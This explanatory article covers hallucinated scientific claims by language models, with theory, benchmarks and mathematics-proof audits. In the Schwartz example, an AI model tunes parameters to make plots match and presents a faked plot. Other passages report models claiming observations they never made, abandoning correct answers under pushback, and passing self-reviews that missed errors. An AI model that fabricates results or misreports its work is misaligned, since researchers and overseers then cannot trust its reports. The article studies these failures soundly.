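# Hallucinated scientific claims from language models, and how simulation and experiment check them

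## What a hallucinated scientific claim is

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false or unsupported and presents it as fact. A hallucinated scientific claim is such a statement about how the world behaves, or about what somebody measured, calculated or proved. It can read exactly like a correct claim, so careful reading will not always expose it. Somebody has to check it, which here means comparing it with something other than the model's own text, such as an equation, a simulation or an experiment.

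In one example, a YouTuber who posts as FatherPhi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what happens when a person holds a pen horizontally with both hands and lets go of one end. All three predicted that the free end would swing down, according to *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* (Science News, 2026). He then let go on camera, and the pen stayed level in his other hand. When he asked what had happened, ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected." The chatbots easily named the pen's colour and brand, so poor image recognition doesn't explain the error. In the recording, FatherPhi's *ChatGPT pen test yields unexpected results in 2026*, ChatGPT then explained the level pen by saying that he still held both ends. When he showed his free hand, it said he must be balancing the pen very carefully.

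The prediction would be correct for a rod on a hinge, which swings down under its own weight because a hinge cannot resist turning. A person holding a pen can resist the turning with their fingers. If they grip a pen of mass m and length L at one end, its weight acts at the midpoint, so their fingers must supply a torque (a turning force) of mgL/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 10-gram marker 14 centimetres long, this is about 0.007 newton-metres, hundreds of times less than it takes to open a tight jar.

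Arguing with the chatbot would not have reliably helped either. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, the newsletter writer Sam Illingworth (2026) describes how researchers at UNESCO and University College London challenged correct climate answers from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Whether a chatbot sticks to an answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the answer is right.

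### Four cases

Published definitions of hallucination vary in breadth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", while the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also includes information that is not fully grounded or verifiable. Science needs the broader definition because an invented measurement is not evidence for the true value, even if it happens to be close to it.

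The simplest hallucinated claim is a false statement of fact. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a research paper he had written, and Claude wrote that it proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups, he explains in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), and did not examine memory. Anyone could have found the error by opening the paper, but only someone who already doubted the summary would have checked.

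An invalid derivation is a chain of reasoning in which some step does not follow, though the conclusion may still be true. For example, a model might write, "Gravity pulls on every pendulum bob with the same force, so the period of the swing does not depend on the bob's mass." The period of a simple pendulum is independent of mass, but the pull on a bob is mg, which grows with its mass. If every bob did feel the same force F, the period for small swings would be 2π√(mL/F), where L is the length of the string, and heavier bobs would swing more slowly. A reader who looked up only the conclusion would find it confirmed. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), another survey, counts logical fallacies as a separate category of hallucination.

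A fabricated result is a reported number, figure or observation that no run or measurement produced. ChatGPT's account of the rotating pen is one. In *Vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising the model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in high-energy theory and finding that it had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the actual errors. Later he asked it to double-check its work, and it found nothing more to fix. A good-looking plot with uncertainty bands then turned out to be essentially faked. Schwartz still got a paper out of the project in two weeks instead of the usual year, and he calls it technically rigorous, but he found his own expertise essential for judging the model's accuracy. Illingworth's 27% is also a number that nobody measured, so the cases overlap. But a reader needs the published paper to check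 Illingworth's number, while Schwartz needed the record of what the model had run.

Finally, a model can present a hypothesis as a finding, without its uncertainty. In another constructed example, "A trial in 40 patients suggests that the drug may shorten recovery" becomes "the drug shortens recovery". The second sentence might be true, but nobody knows that yet. The closest large study of this error is by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, who had ten models summarise abstracts and articles from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that, across almost 5,000 summaries, they found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. The press release *Prominent chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings, study shows* (2025) adds that most of the models consistently drew broader conclusions than the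 texts supported, and that asking for accuracy made this worse. The 73% is the top of a range, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so it is better evidence of a tendency than of a current error rate.

A guess that the model presents as a guess is not a hallucinated claim, even if it turns out wrong. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are separate claims and that evaluators should not merge them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro made an openly labelled guess in particle physics. Physicists had worked out by hand the scattering amplitudes (quantities that give the probabilities of collision outcomes) for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The model simplified their expressions, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. According to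 Anthropic (2026), another version of the model then derived the same formula and produced a proof after roughly 12 hours, and the result agreed with two relations that physicists already trusted. If the proof had failed, the formula would have been a wrong conjecture, which is common in physics.

Some systems are designed to hold several competing hypotheses, which cannot all be right. Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, gave each hypothesis a probability, ran experiments chosen to distinguish between them and updated the probabilities, as its co-creator Ross King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. It never had to assert any of the hypotheses before the results came in.

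### How far the word should stretch

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers adopted the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if true, and later writers extended it to factual error in general. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading venues and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty and four said that their own work had done so.

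Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online verification, thinks this drift has made the term "nearly worthless". In a 2025 passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval, he reserves it for things made up from nothing. In his view, a chatbot that faithfully summarises a misleading web page gives a wrong answer but does not hallucinate. At the other extreme, the web developer Hidde de Vries passes on the argument that everything a language model generates is a hallucination, and some of it happens to be true. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) objects to the word because it makes the models sound mad. The essay argues that they guess for the same reason a pupil guesses on a multiple-choice test.

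The widest usage doesn't help anyone check a claim, because it covers both the swinging pen and a correct law of motion. Caulfield's distinction between inventing a fact and copying a bad source matters to engineers, because the two errors need different fixes. It matters less to someone checking a scientific claim, because the same experiment refutes the claim whether the model made it up or copied it from a source. The checker's task does change depending on whether the model asserted the claim or offered it as a possibility, which is the distinction Kim and colleagues want researchers to make.

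They also propose a test for sorting hallucinations by cause. An evaluator rewords the question about ten times without adding hints. If any wording gets the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge but misapplied it. If none does, and the model never admits doubt, it probably lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. This test is useful for questions with known answers, but new scientific claims have no answer key, so they have to be checked by simulation or experiment.

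### What a language model does, and what an agent adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

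Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that real text scores a high probability, and further training steers it towards answers that graders reward. A chatbot does not consult live data by default, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* points out; it works from statistical patterns in its training text. No step in the loop compares the finished sentence with a pen. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues on statistical grounds that errors would appear even if the training text contained none.)

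A language model's output can still be true. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane, a result that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called a milestone (Last Week in AI, 2026). But true and false claims are hard to tell apart because models produce both by the same procedure and in the same confident prose.

Training a model on better data does not eliminate hallucinated claims, as Meta found in November 2022 with Galactica, a language model for science. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, described its training corpus as "highly curated", and VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports that it included 48 million scientific papers. When academics tried the model for The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (2022), its output used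 the right buzzwords but got details wrong. Meta took the public demo down after three days.

An agent is a language model running in a loop that lets it act. The model writes a command, and other software carries it out and adds the output to the text the model continues from. The command might start a web search, run a program or move a robot arm. An agent's trace is the full record of what it wrote, ran and received.

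The loop gives the model results from outside its own text, which a bare chatbot lacks. In mathematics, these results can come from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus pairs a Gemini model with Lean in this way. But the agent's final report is still generated text and can differ from the trace, so auditors compare the two. Mistakes are also more serious. King notes that a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment or put people in danger, whereas a false sentence is a nuisance.

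### Terms for checking, tried on the pen

Suppose a programmer tests the chatbots' prediction with a simulator, a program that computes how a system behaves from stated physical laws and starting conditions. The programmer models the pen as a uniform rod on a frictionless hinge, and the simulated pen swings down, as ChatGPT said. Energy conservation gives the exact speed at which such a rod passes the vertical, √(3g/L), or about 14.5 radians per second for the 14-centimetre marker. If the program returns that figure, it has passed one test of code verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly.

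The program runs correctly but gives the wrong answer because it models a hand as a hinge. Validation is the separate task of showing that the equations describe the real system well enough for the question. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) gives the usual slogans: verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is, roughly, "solving the right equations".

Reproduction and replication differ in a similar way. The National Academies' *10 Things to Know About Reproducibility and Replicability* uses "reproducibility" for results obtained with the same data, code and methods, and "replicability" for results across separate studies of the same question that each collect their own data. Anyone who reruns the hinge program will reproduce the downward swing every time, but replicating FatherPhi's demonstration requires another person to repeat it with another pen. The National Academies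 caution that one successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and one failure does not conclusively refute it.

A claim can also hold in one regime, a range of conditions within which a system behaves in one way, and fail in another. If a 10-kilogram steel bar two metres long replaces the marker, the torque at the hand rises to about 98 newton-metres, far more than a wrist can supply, and the chatbots' prediction is right.

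The mechanism, the stated reason why a result holds, needs its own test. By the end of the recording, ChatGPT had accepted that the pen stayed level and attributed this to careful balancing. The result was true but the mechanism was false, because a balanced object is supported under its centre of mass, and FatherPhi was holding the pen by one end. Loosening the fingers without moving the hand would show whether the pen was balanced or gripped, since only a gripped pen would drop.

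### From cheap checks to costly ones

The quickest check is usually to restate the claim precisely enough that it could be wrong and compare it with known equations, which may take ten minutes with a pencil. A simulation takes computing time, plus the less visible work of showing that the simulator suits the question. Testing the explanation means changing the conditions and running the simulation again, often many times. To audit the reported work, a skilled person has to spend hours going through the trace, the code and the data to see whether each result came from its reported source. A laboratory experiment needs instruments, materials and sometimes months, and for an independent replication other people have to do it all again. It makes sense to go in roughly this order, since a claim that contradicts the conservation of energy does not justify a month of laboratory time. There are exceptions.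 When an agent reports a surprising number, looking at the trace may be the quickest way to learn whether the number exists, and a simple experiment with a pen takes less time than the algebra.

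## Why language models state false conclusions fluently

A language model would make false statements even if all its training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for models that have just finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They then argue that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. An earlier version of the argument appeared in the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

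The mathematics applies best to isolated facts such as birthdays. Scientific conclusions can also go wrong in ways that it doesn't describe.

### Errors from error-free text

A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false claims, and neither does one that recites random documents from its training text. But both are bad at predicting new text, and pretraining rewards good prediction. So the proof has to show that a model that predicts text well will also make errors.

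It does this by comparing writing with marking. Suppose an examiner has a pile of plausible statements. Half come from error-free training text and half are random false statements, and the examiner must label each one as valid or an error. Kalai and colleagues call this the Is-It-Valid problem. Any language model can do the job, because it gives every statement a probability: if the probability is above a cutoff, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". The following bound links the model's mistakes as an examiner to its mistakes as a writer:

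err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is the fraction of the pile that it mislabels. V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, so |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors. The cutoff is 1/|E|. δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the cutoff and the total probability that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

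The proof handles the two kinds of mislabelling separately. If the model labels a false statement valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other mistake is to label true statements as errors. Suppose the model mislabels true statements that account for 40% of the training distribution, and so 20% of the pile. A well-calibrated model must then also put about 40% of its own probability below the cutoff. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the cutoff gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements.

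A single birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the model labels them all as errors. It mislabels only the true half of the pile, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

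If the model answers "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. The bound still holds because δ rises to 1 when the model puts all its probability on a reply that the training text in this example never gives. Under the theorem, a model can therefore be honest, but it can't both match its training text closely and avoid errors on facts it had no way to learn.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss when all the above-cutoff probabilities are scaled up or down together. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training should make that adjustment. OpenAI's GPT-4 data, reprinted in the preprint, fit this account, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

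### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to label spelling mistakes well because spelling follows patterns. No pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so the model needs to have seen the birthday. Alan Turing found a way to use existing data to estimate how much remains unseen. For example, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth.

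Kalai and colleagues apply this to text. Their singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, has some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

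|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. With a hundred million training examples and δ at zero, the corrections bring 20% down to 18.0%. With one million they bring it down to 7.7%, so "at least 20%" is really a statement about large data sets. The theorem also has a matching upper bound. A calibrated learner can memorise every fact it has seen, guess at the rest and end up with an error rate close to sr.

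This explanation fits country capitals, which appear often in training text and which models rarely get wrong. It fits references to scientific papers less well. A paper's title usually appears on several web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so few titles should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

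Some errors do come from the way a model represents its subject. In the preprint's tests, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

### Why grading keeps guessing alive

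After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements, and they compare versions by their scores on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know".

If a correct answer scores 1 point and an error or abstention scores 0, a model that is 30% sure of an answer has an expected score of 0.3 if it answers, so it should answer. It should do so even if it is only 1% sure. If an error instead loses 3 points, the expected score for answering at 30% confidence is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8, so abstaining is better.

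More generally, if the model's chance of being right is c and an error loses L points, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)L. This is positive when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, the examiner should set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a 50% threshold, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives this formula but prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which the later version corrects to 3. A model that is 70% sure should abstain at that threshold, but with a penalty of 2 it gains 0.1 points on average by answering. With a penalty of 3 it loses 0.2.

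Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model is more accurate, but if each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from declining to guess.

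One proposal is for each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero and would have done better to answer nothing. Newer models have since replaced these four.

This is good evidence that popular tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that the tests cause finished models to guess, because the experiment changed the instructions and not the training. Showing the cause directly would require training the same model under two scoring rules and comparing the results.

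### Where the theory stops

Unlike birthdays, many scientific claims can be worked out from other knowledge. For example, a pendulum 37 centimetres long would take about 3.0 seconds to swing back and forth on the Moon. A model that has never seen that number can still get it right if it has the formula and the Moon's gravity. We can learn little about claims of this kind from the singleton rate.

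The theory's treatment of new statements also fits birthdays, which follow no pattern, better than scientific discoveries. *Innovation* (2026) analyses an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, in which a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of meeting a fact absent from its training text. The theorem assumes that true facts are sparse among plausible statements and that the unseen ones follow no exploitable pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a novel statement is likely to be a hallucination under these assumptions. But a discovery is a novel statement that is true, and scientists find such statements by using patterns that make some unseen statements much more probable than others.

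A model can sometimes work out a claim it has never seen. It can also fail to do so for reasons unrelated to rare facts, such as the length of the derivation. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 90%, each step would have to be about 99.9% reliable.

The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. A model could also average 99% per step by getting 99 derivations in a hundred entirely right and one entirely wrong, or by making exactly one error in every derivation, leaving none perfect. A model may also notice a mistake and correct it. The 37% therefore illustrates why long derivations are fragile, but it isn't an estimate for any real model.

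A model can also give the familiar answer to a problem that has been altered. Asked whether a pound of lead is heavier than two pounds of feathers, a model may reply that they weigh the same, which is the correct answer to the well-known riddle about a pound of each. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, cites a 2024 study in which researchers altered the text of mathematics problems and accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points in one variant.

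Finally, a model that reasons only in text gets no feedback from the physical world. If it makes a sign error in step four, it carries the error into step five, and no measurement contradicts it. A student working on paper has the same problem, but can stop and test the result with a simple experiment.

### Physics in altered worlds

When a model answers an ordinary physics question correctly, it is hard to tell whether it derived the answer or recalled it from a textbook. Zhang therefore tested models on three worlds with different physical laws, describing what an observer would see in each but not stating the laws.

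In the F = mv world, force sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration. A block reaches full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. Another world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier bodies fall faster and a vacuum is impossible. In Decay World, the measurable state of every closed system shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of an orbit. No friction or other mechanism causes the loss. The amplitude of a weight on a spring falls from 10 centimetres to 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, by the same arithmetic as the hundred-step derivation.

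Each trial had four stages. The model inferred rules from 10 to 12 observations, rewrote them for somebody else to apply, used them to predict new situations, and reviewed its work for errors. Each stage ran in a fresh session that carried over only what the model had written earlier. Zhang banned terms such as "acceleration" and "energy" to make it harder for the model to import standard physics, and set the pass criteria in advance. A Claude model and a GPT model judged the results, and a human audit settled their disagreements. Three models each attempted every world five times, for 45 trials in all.

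| World | Claude Opus 4.7 passes | GPT-5.5 passes | Gemini 3.1 Pro passes | Total | Self-review missed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 5 of 6 flawed trials |
| Aristotle | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 | 7 of 9 flawed trials |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 flawed trials |

The F = mv score understates how well the models did on the physics. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three because its list of rules was redundant or badly organised. On physics alone, the three models passed 9 of 15 trials. Most of the six failures came from Gemini, which reintroduced F = ma in four of its five trials.

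In Decay World the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction of change, so checking only the direction would have missed the 23 that had the wrong size. The most common mistake was to treat energy as the thing that decays and calculate the measured quantity from it. For the spring, this mistake would give an amplitude of about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds instead of 3.7, because a spring's energy depends on the square of its amplitude.

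Self-review did not help much. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained a physics error, the model reviewed its work and reported no earlier error. Schwartz had a similar experience when he asked Claude to double-check its calculation.

The sample is small, and Zhang presents the results as a description of 45 trials, not a ranking of models. The grading was also strict. One wrong prediction failed a whole trial, and a response could fail for naming a banned concept even to deny that it applied. The judges were unreliable too. The Claude judge agreed with the human audit in 3 of the 17 disputed Aristotle cases and 10 of the 12 disputed F = mv cases. The audit would not have caught mistakes that both judges made. It would help to know how often human physicists pass the same test, since some of them would probably also use the concept of energy in Decay World.

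### Can text alone teach physics?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can learn a usable model of physics from text. Those who think it can argue that the surest way to predict the last line of an unseen worked problem is to solve it, so training on enough worked problems could favour internal machinery for solving them. There is some evidence that models have more of this ability than their quick answers suggest. Zhang cites a 2022 experiment in which examples with intermediate steps raised the score of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 56.9%. In Zhang's own F = mv tests, which are closer to physics, GPT-5.5 read 12 plain descriptions of a fictional world and found its law in every trial.

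Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, they argue that training on likelihood rewards text that is locally coherent, whether or not each statement follows from the last. On this view, a model learns to complete patterns, and its reasoning fails on unfamiliar problems. The 23 wrong sizes in Decay World look like this kind of failure. Text also leaves out many facts that people rarely write down because they seem obvious, such as that a pen stays level if you hold it firmly by one end.

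The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that generating pixels is different from having a causal model of the world. His argument applies to OpenAI's later video generator Sora, which the company at first described as an implicit simulator of physics. If he is right, even a system that has seen many falling objects may not have learned why they fall, and text gives a model less evidence than video does. Zhang adds that an internal model of the world would not be enough for science, because a system might have one and still be unable to write it down as a theory that others can check.

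Ordinary exam scores can't show whether a model recalled an answer or derived it, since both produce right answers. The altered worlds are better evidence, and they count against the strongest sceptical view. A system that could only repeat familiar physics would hardly have correctly predicted the results of an unfamiliar law in nine of 15 trials. But the models predicted the direction of an effect much better than its size, at least where a familiar formula gave a different answer. A model's account of which way something will change may therefore deserve more trust than its estimate of how much.

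### What abstention, tools and checkable answers change

Some of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable is about whether a model has to answer. Mohsin and colleagues say that it is inevitable. In one of their proofs, they number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the "truth" so that model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 is wrong on question 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about something. But they define this truth only to get that result, and nothing in the proof connects it with physics.

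They also claim that every model errs on infinitely many questions, but the printed proof contains a mistake. It pairs question k with model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model is paired with only one question designed to make it err. Pairing each model with infinitely many questions would repair the proof.

Another of their theorems concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No program can answer this correctly in every case, so a model that must say yes or no will be wrong infinitely often, but a model that may say "I don't know" can avoid these errors. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The preprint gives the trivial example of a program with a database of answers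 and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else.

Abstaining can lose correct answers, though. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA this cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut its right answers from 71% to 61%, so the more careful version would score lower on an accuracy leaderboard. The method also catches only errors that vary between the two answers. All three chatbots gave the same wrong answer about the pen, and a model that repeats a wrong answer doesn't abstain. In research, a model that abstained whenever it was unsure would withhold conjectures worth testing, so it is often better for it to state the guess and label it as one.

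Different tools help with different errors. A web search can supply a fact that appeared only once in the training text, or not at all. A program can do long arithmetic without mistakes. In Decay World, one line of code multiplying by 0.99 every second would have got the sizes right, but only if the model had applied it to the measured quantity and not to the energy. When a search finds nothing, grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards a guess. Agents also sometimes ignore the results from their tools.

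Developers can also train a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its weights towards the attempts that passed. This rewards the model for being right and not only for sounding like its training text. But if the reward is one for a right answer and zero for anything else, a model that is 30% sure still has a higher expected reward if it guesses than if it declines to answer. A check on the final answer also gives full marks to a derivation that reached it through a false step, or to a proof with an unjustified premise. Language models that act as graders sometimes accept long wrong solutions, even in mathematics. Open questions in science usually have no stored answer for a program to check against.

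## False proofs and how they are caught

An expert can show that a proof is wrong without measuring anything, which makes mathematics a good subject for studying false arguments from language models. Checking can still take days, because a research proof may run to ten pages and one false sentence in the middle can invalidate the rest.

### Ten questions with hidden answers

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had already solved each one in roughly five pages or less, but had kept the solutions offline so that a model couldn't look them up. They put the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, using one prompt that allowed web searches and another that discouraged them (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). There was no formal marking scheme, but each question's author read the best attempts and wrote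 a short post-mortem.

According to Scientific American, the models produced confident proofs for every problem, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct, and a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. According to the post-mortems, however, ChatGPT wrote that it could not answer the sixth question and offered a correct but weaker result. The best solution to the tenth was more efficient than the one by the question's author, Tamara Kolda, but she then found its main idea in an existing paper.

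OpenAI also tried the questions on an unreleased model and judged at least five of its ten attempts likely to be correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had first counted a sixth, on question 2, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry and picked the best of several attempts.

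For the second round, in June, the organisers wrote new questions and ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees reading each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, and 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five questions. ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models repeatedly to work on one problem, passed on six and produced nothing on another because of a technical fault. One of ProofCouncil's proofs, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, was new to the referees and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

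By October the best systems could solve most of a new set of ten questions. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven and ProofCouncil nine, while a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five models behind ProofCouncil, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions changed each time, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but the improvement since February is large.

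The October round also penalised wrong answers. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and declining a question scored zero. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five questions and solved three of the other five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). A model can evidently hold back a proof it doubts, although one entry isn't enough to establish that the penalty was the reason.

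### Four ways for a proof to fail

One of the February questions, from Fields medalist Martin Hairer, concerned the Φ⁴₃ measure. This is a probability distribution over random fields in a three-dimensional box, and it describes one of the few interacting quantum theories that mathematicians can construct rigorously. Hairer asked whether adding the same smooth function ψ to every field gives a measure equivalent to the original. Two measures are equivalent if they assign probability zero to exactly the same events.

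A bell curve shifted one unit to the right is equivalent to the original, because both curves give some probability to every interval. But if you add 2 to a random number between 0 and 1, the result always falls where the original number never does. Mathematicians call two such distributions mutually singular.

Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that the Φ⁴₃ measure and its shift by ψ are mutually singular for every smooth ψ that isn't zero everywhere. They used a quantity, calculated from the field at finer and finer resolution, that shrinks to zero for almost every field drawn from the original measure. Adding ψ to the field contributes a term that grows too fast for the quantity to shrink to zero, so the quantity can be used to distinguish shifted fields from unshifted ones.

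Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted the errors in the post-mortems into four types. Their main example of an **unjustified premise** is the model's answer to Hairer's question. The model assumed that the Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the free field measure, which describes a field without interactions. This is true in two dimensions but false in three. The rest of the argument was valid. A smooth shift of the free field gives an equivalent measure, so if Φ⁴₃ were equivalent to the free field, it would also be equivalent to its own shift.

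A model may support a false step with an **invented citation**. In some runs on a topology question, models cited lemmas that do not exist, and in one run a model made up an entire paper. ChatGPT made a milder error on Hairer's question, citing a real note on his homepage as a detailed proof when it contained only a brief sketch.

A model can also change the problem without saying so. Lauren Williams asked for a random process whose long-run behaviour matches a certain formula, but ruled out processes that use the formula to choose each step. The models offered a standard method that uses the formula this way. The equivalent mistake on Hairer's question would be to solve it in two dimensions, where the answer is yes, and present this as the answer for three.

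Finally, the local steps of a proof may not fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether one could smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. The models correctly smoothed it near each corner, but in one attempt this altered the nearby edges, so the next step no longer applied. A proof for Hairer's question could fail in a similar way. The original and shifted measures are equivalent at any finite resolution, so a model could prove this correctly and then wrongly assume that it also holds in the limit.

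Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then audited eight new proofs, on three of the ten questions. None was correct, and all eight relied on an unjustified premise. One proof introduced the false premise about the free field as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The audit found no confirmed case of an invented citation, so a tool that only checked references would have missed the main errors. The audit can't show how common each type of error is in current models, because it covered only eight proofs, a single reader judged them, and they came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the February test.

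### How referees find the mistake

A referee can sometimes refute a proof without knowing the correct one. In the June round, Larry Guth set a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and one solution relied on two inequalities. A referee considered scaling both boxes by a factor c, which multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Since c can be arbitrarily large or small, neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size.

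Shmuel Weinberger used a counterexample to refute a lemma in the models' proofs for his February question. The lemma says that a map has a fixed point, a point it leaves where it is, whenever a quantity called the Lefschetz number is not zero. Sliding the whole number line sideways moves every point, yet the Lefschetz number of this map, as the models defined it, is −1. Weinberger also pointed out that the proofs used only two properties of the spaces in question, and that known examples have both properties but violate the conclusion, so the proofs could not be repaired without using some further property.

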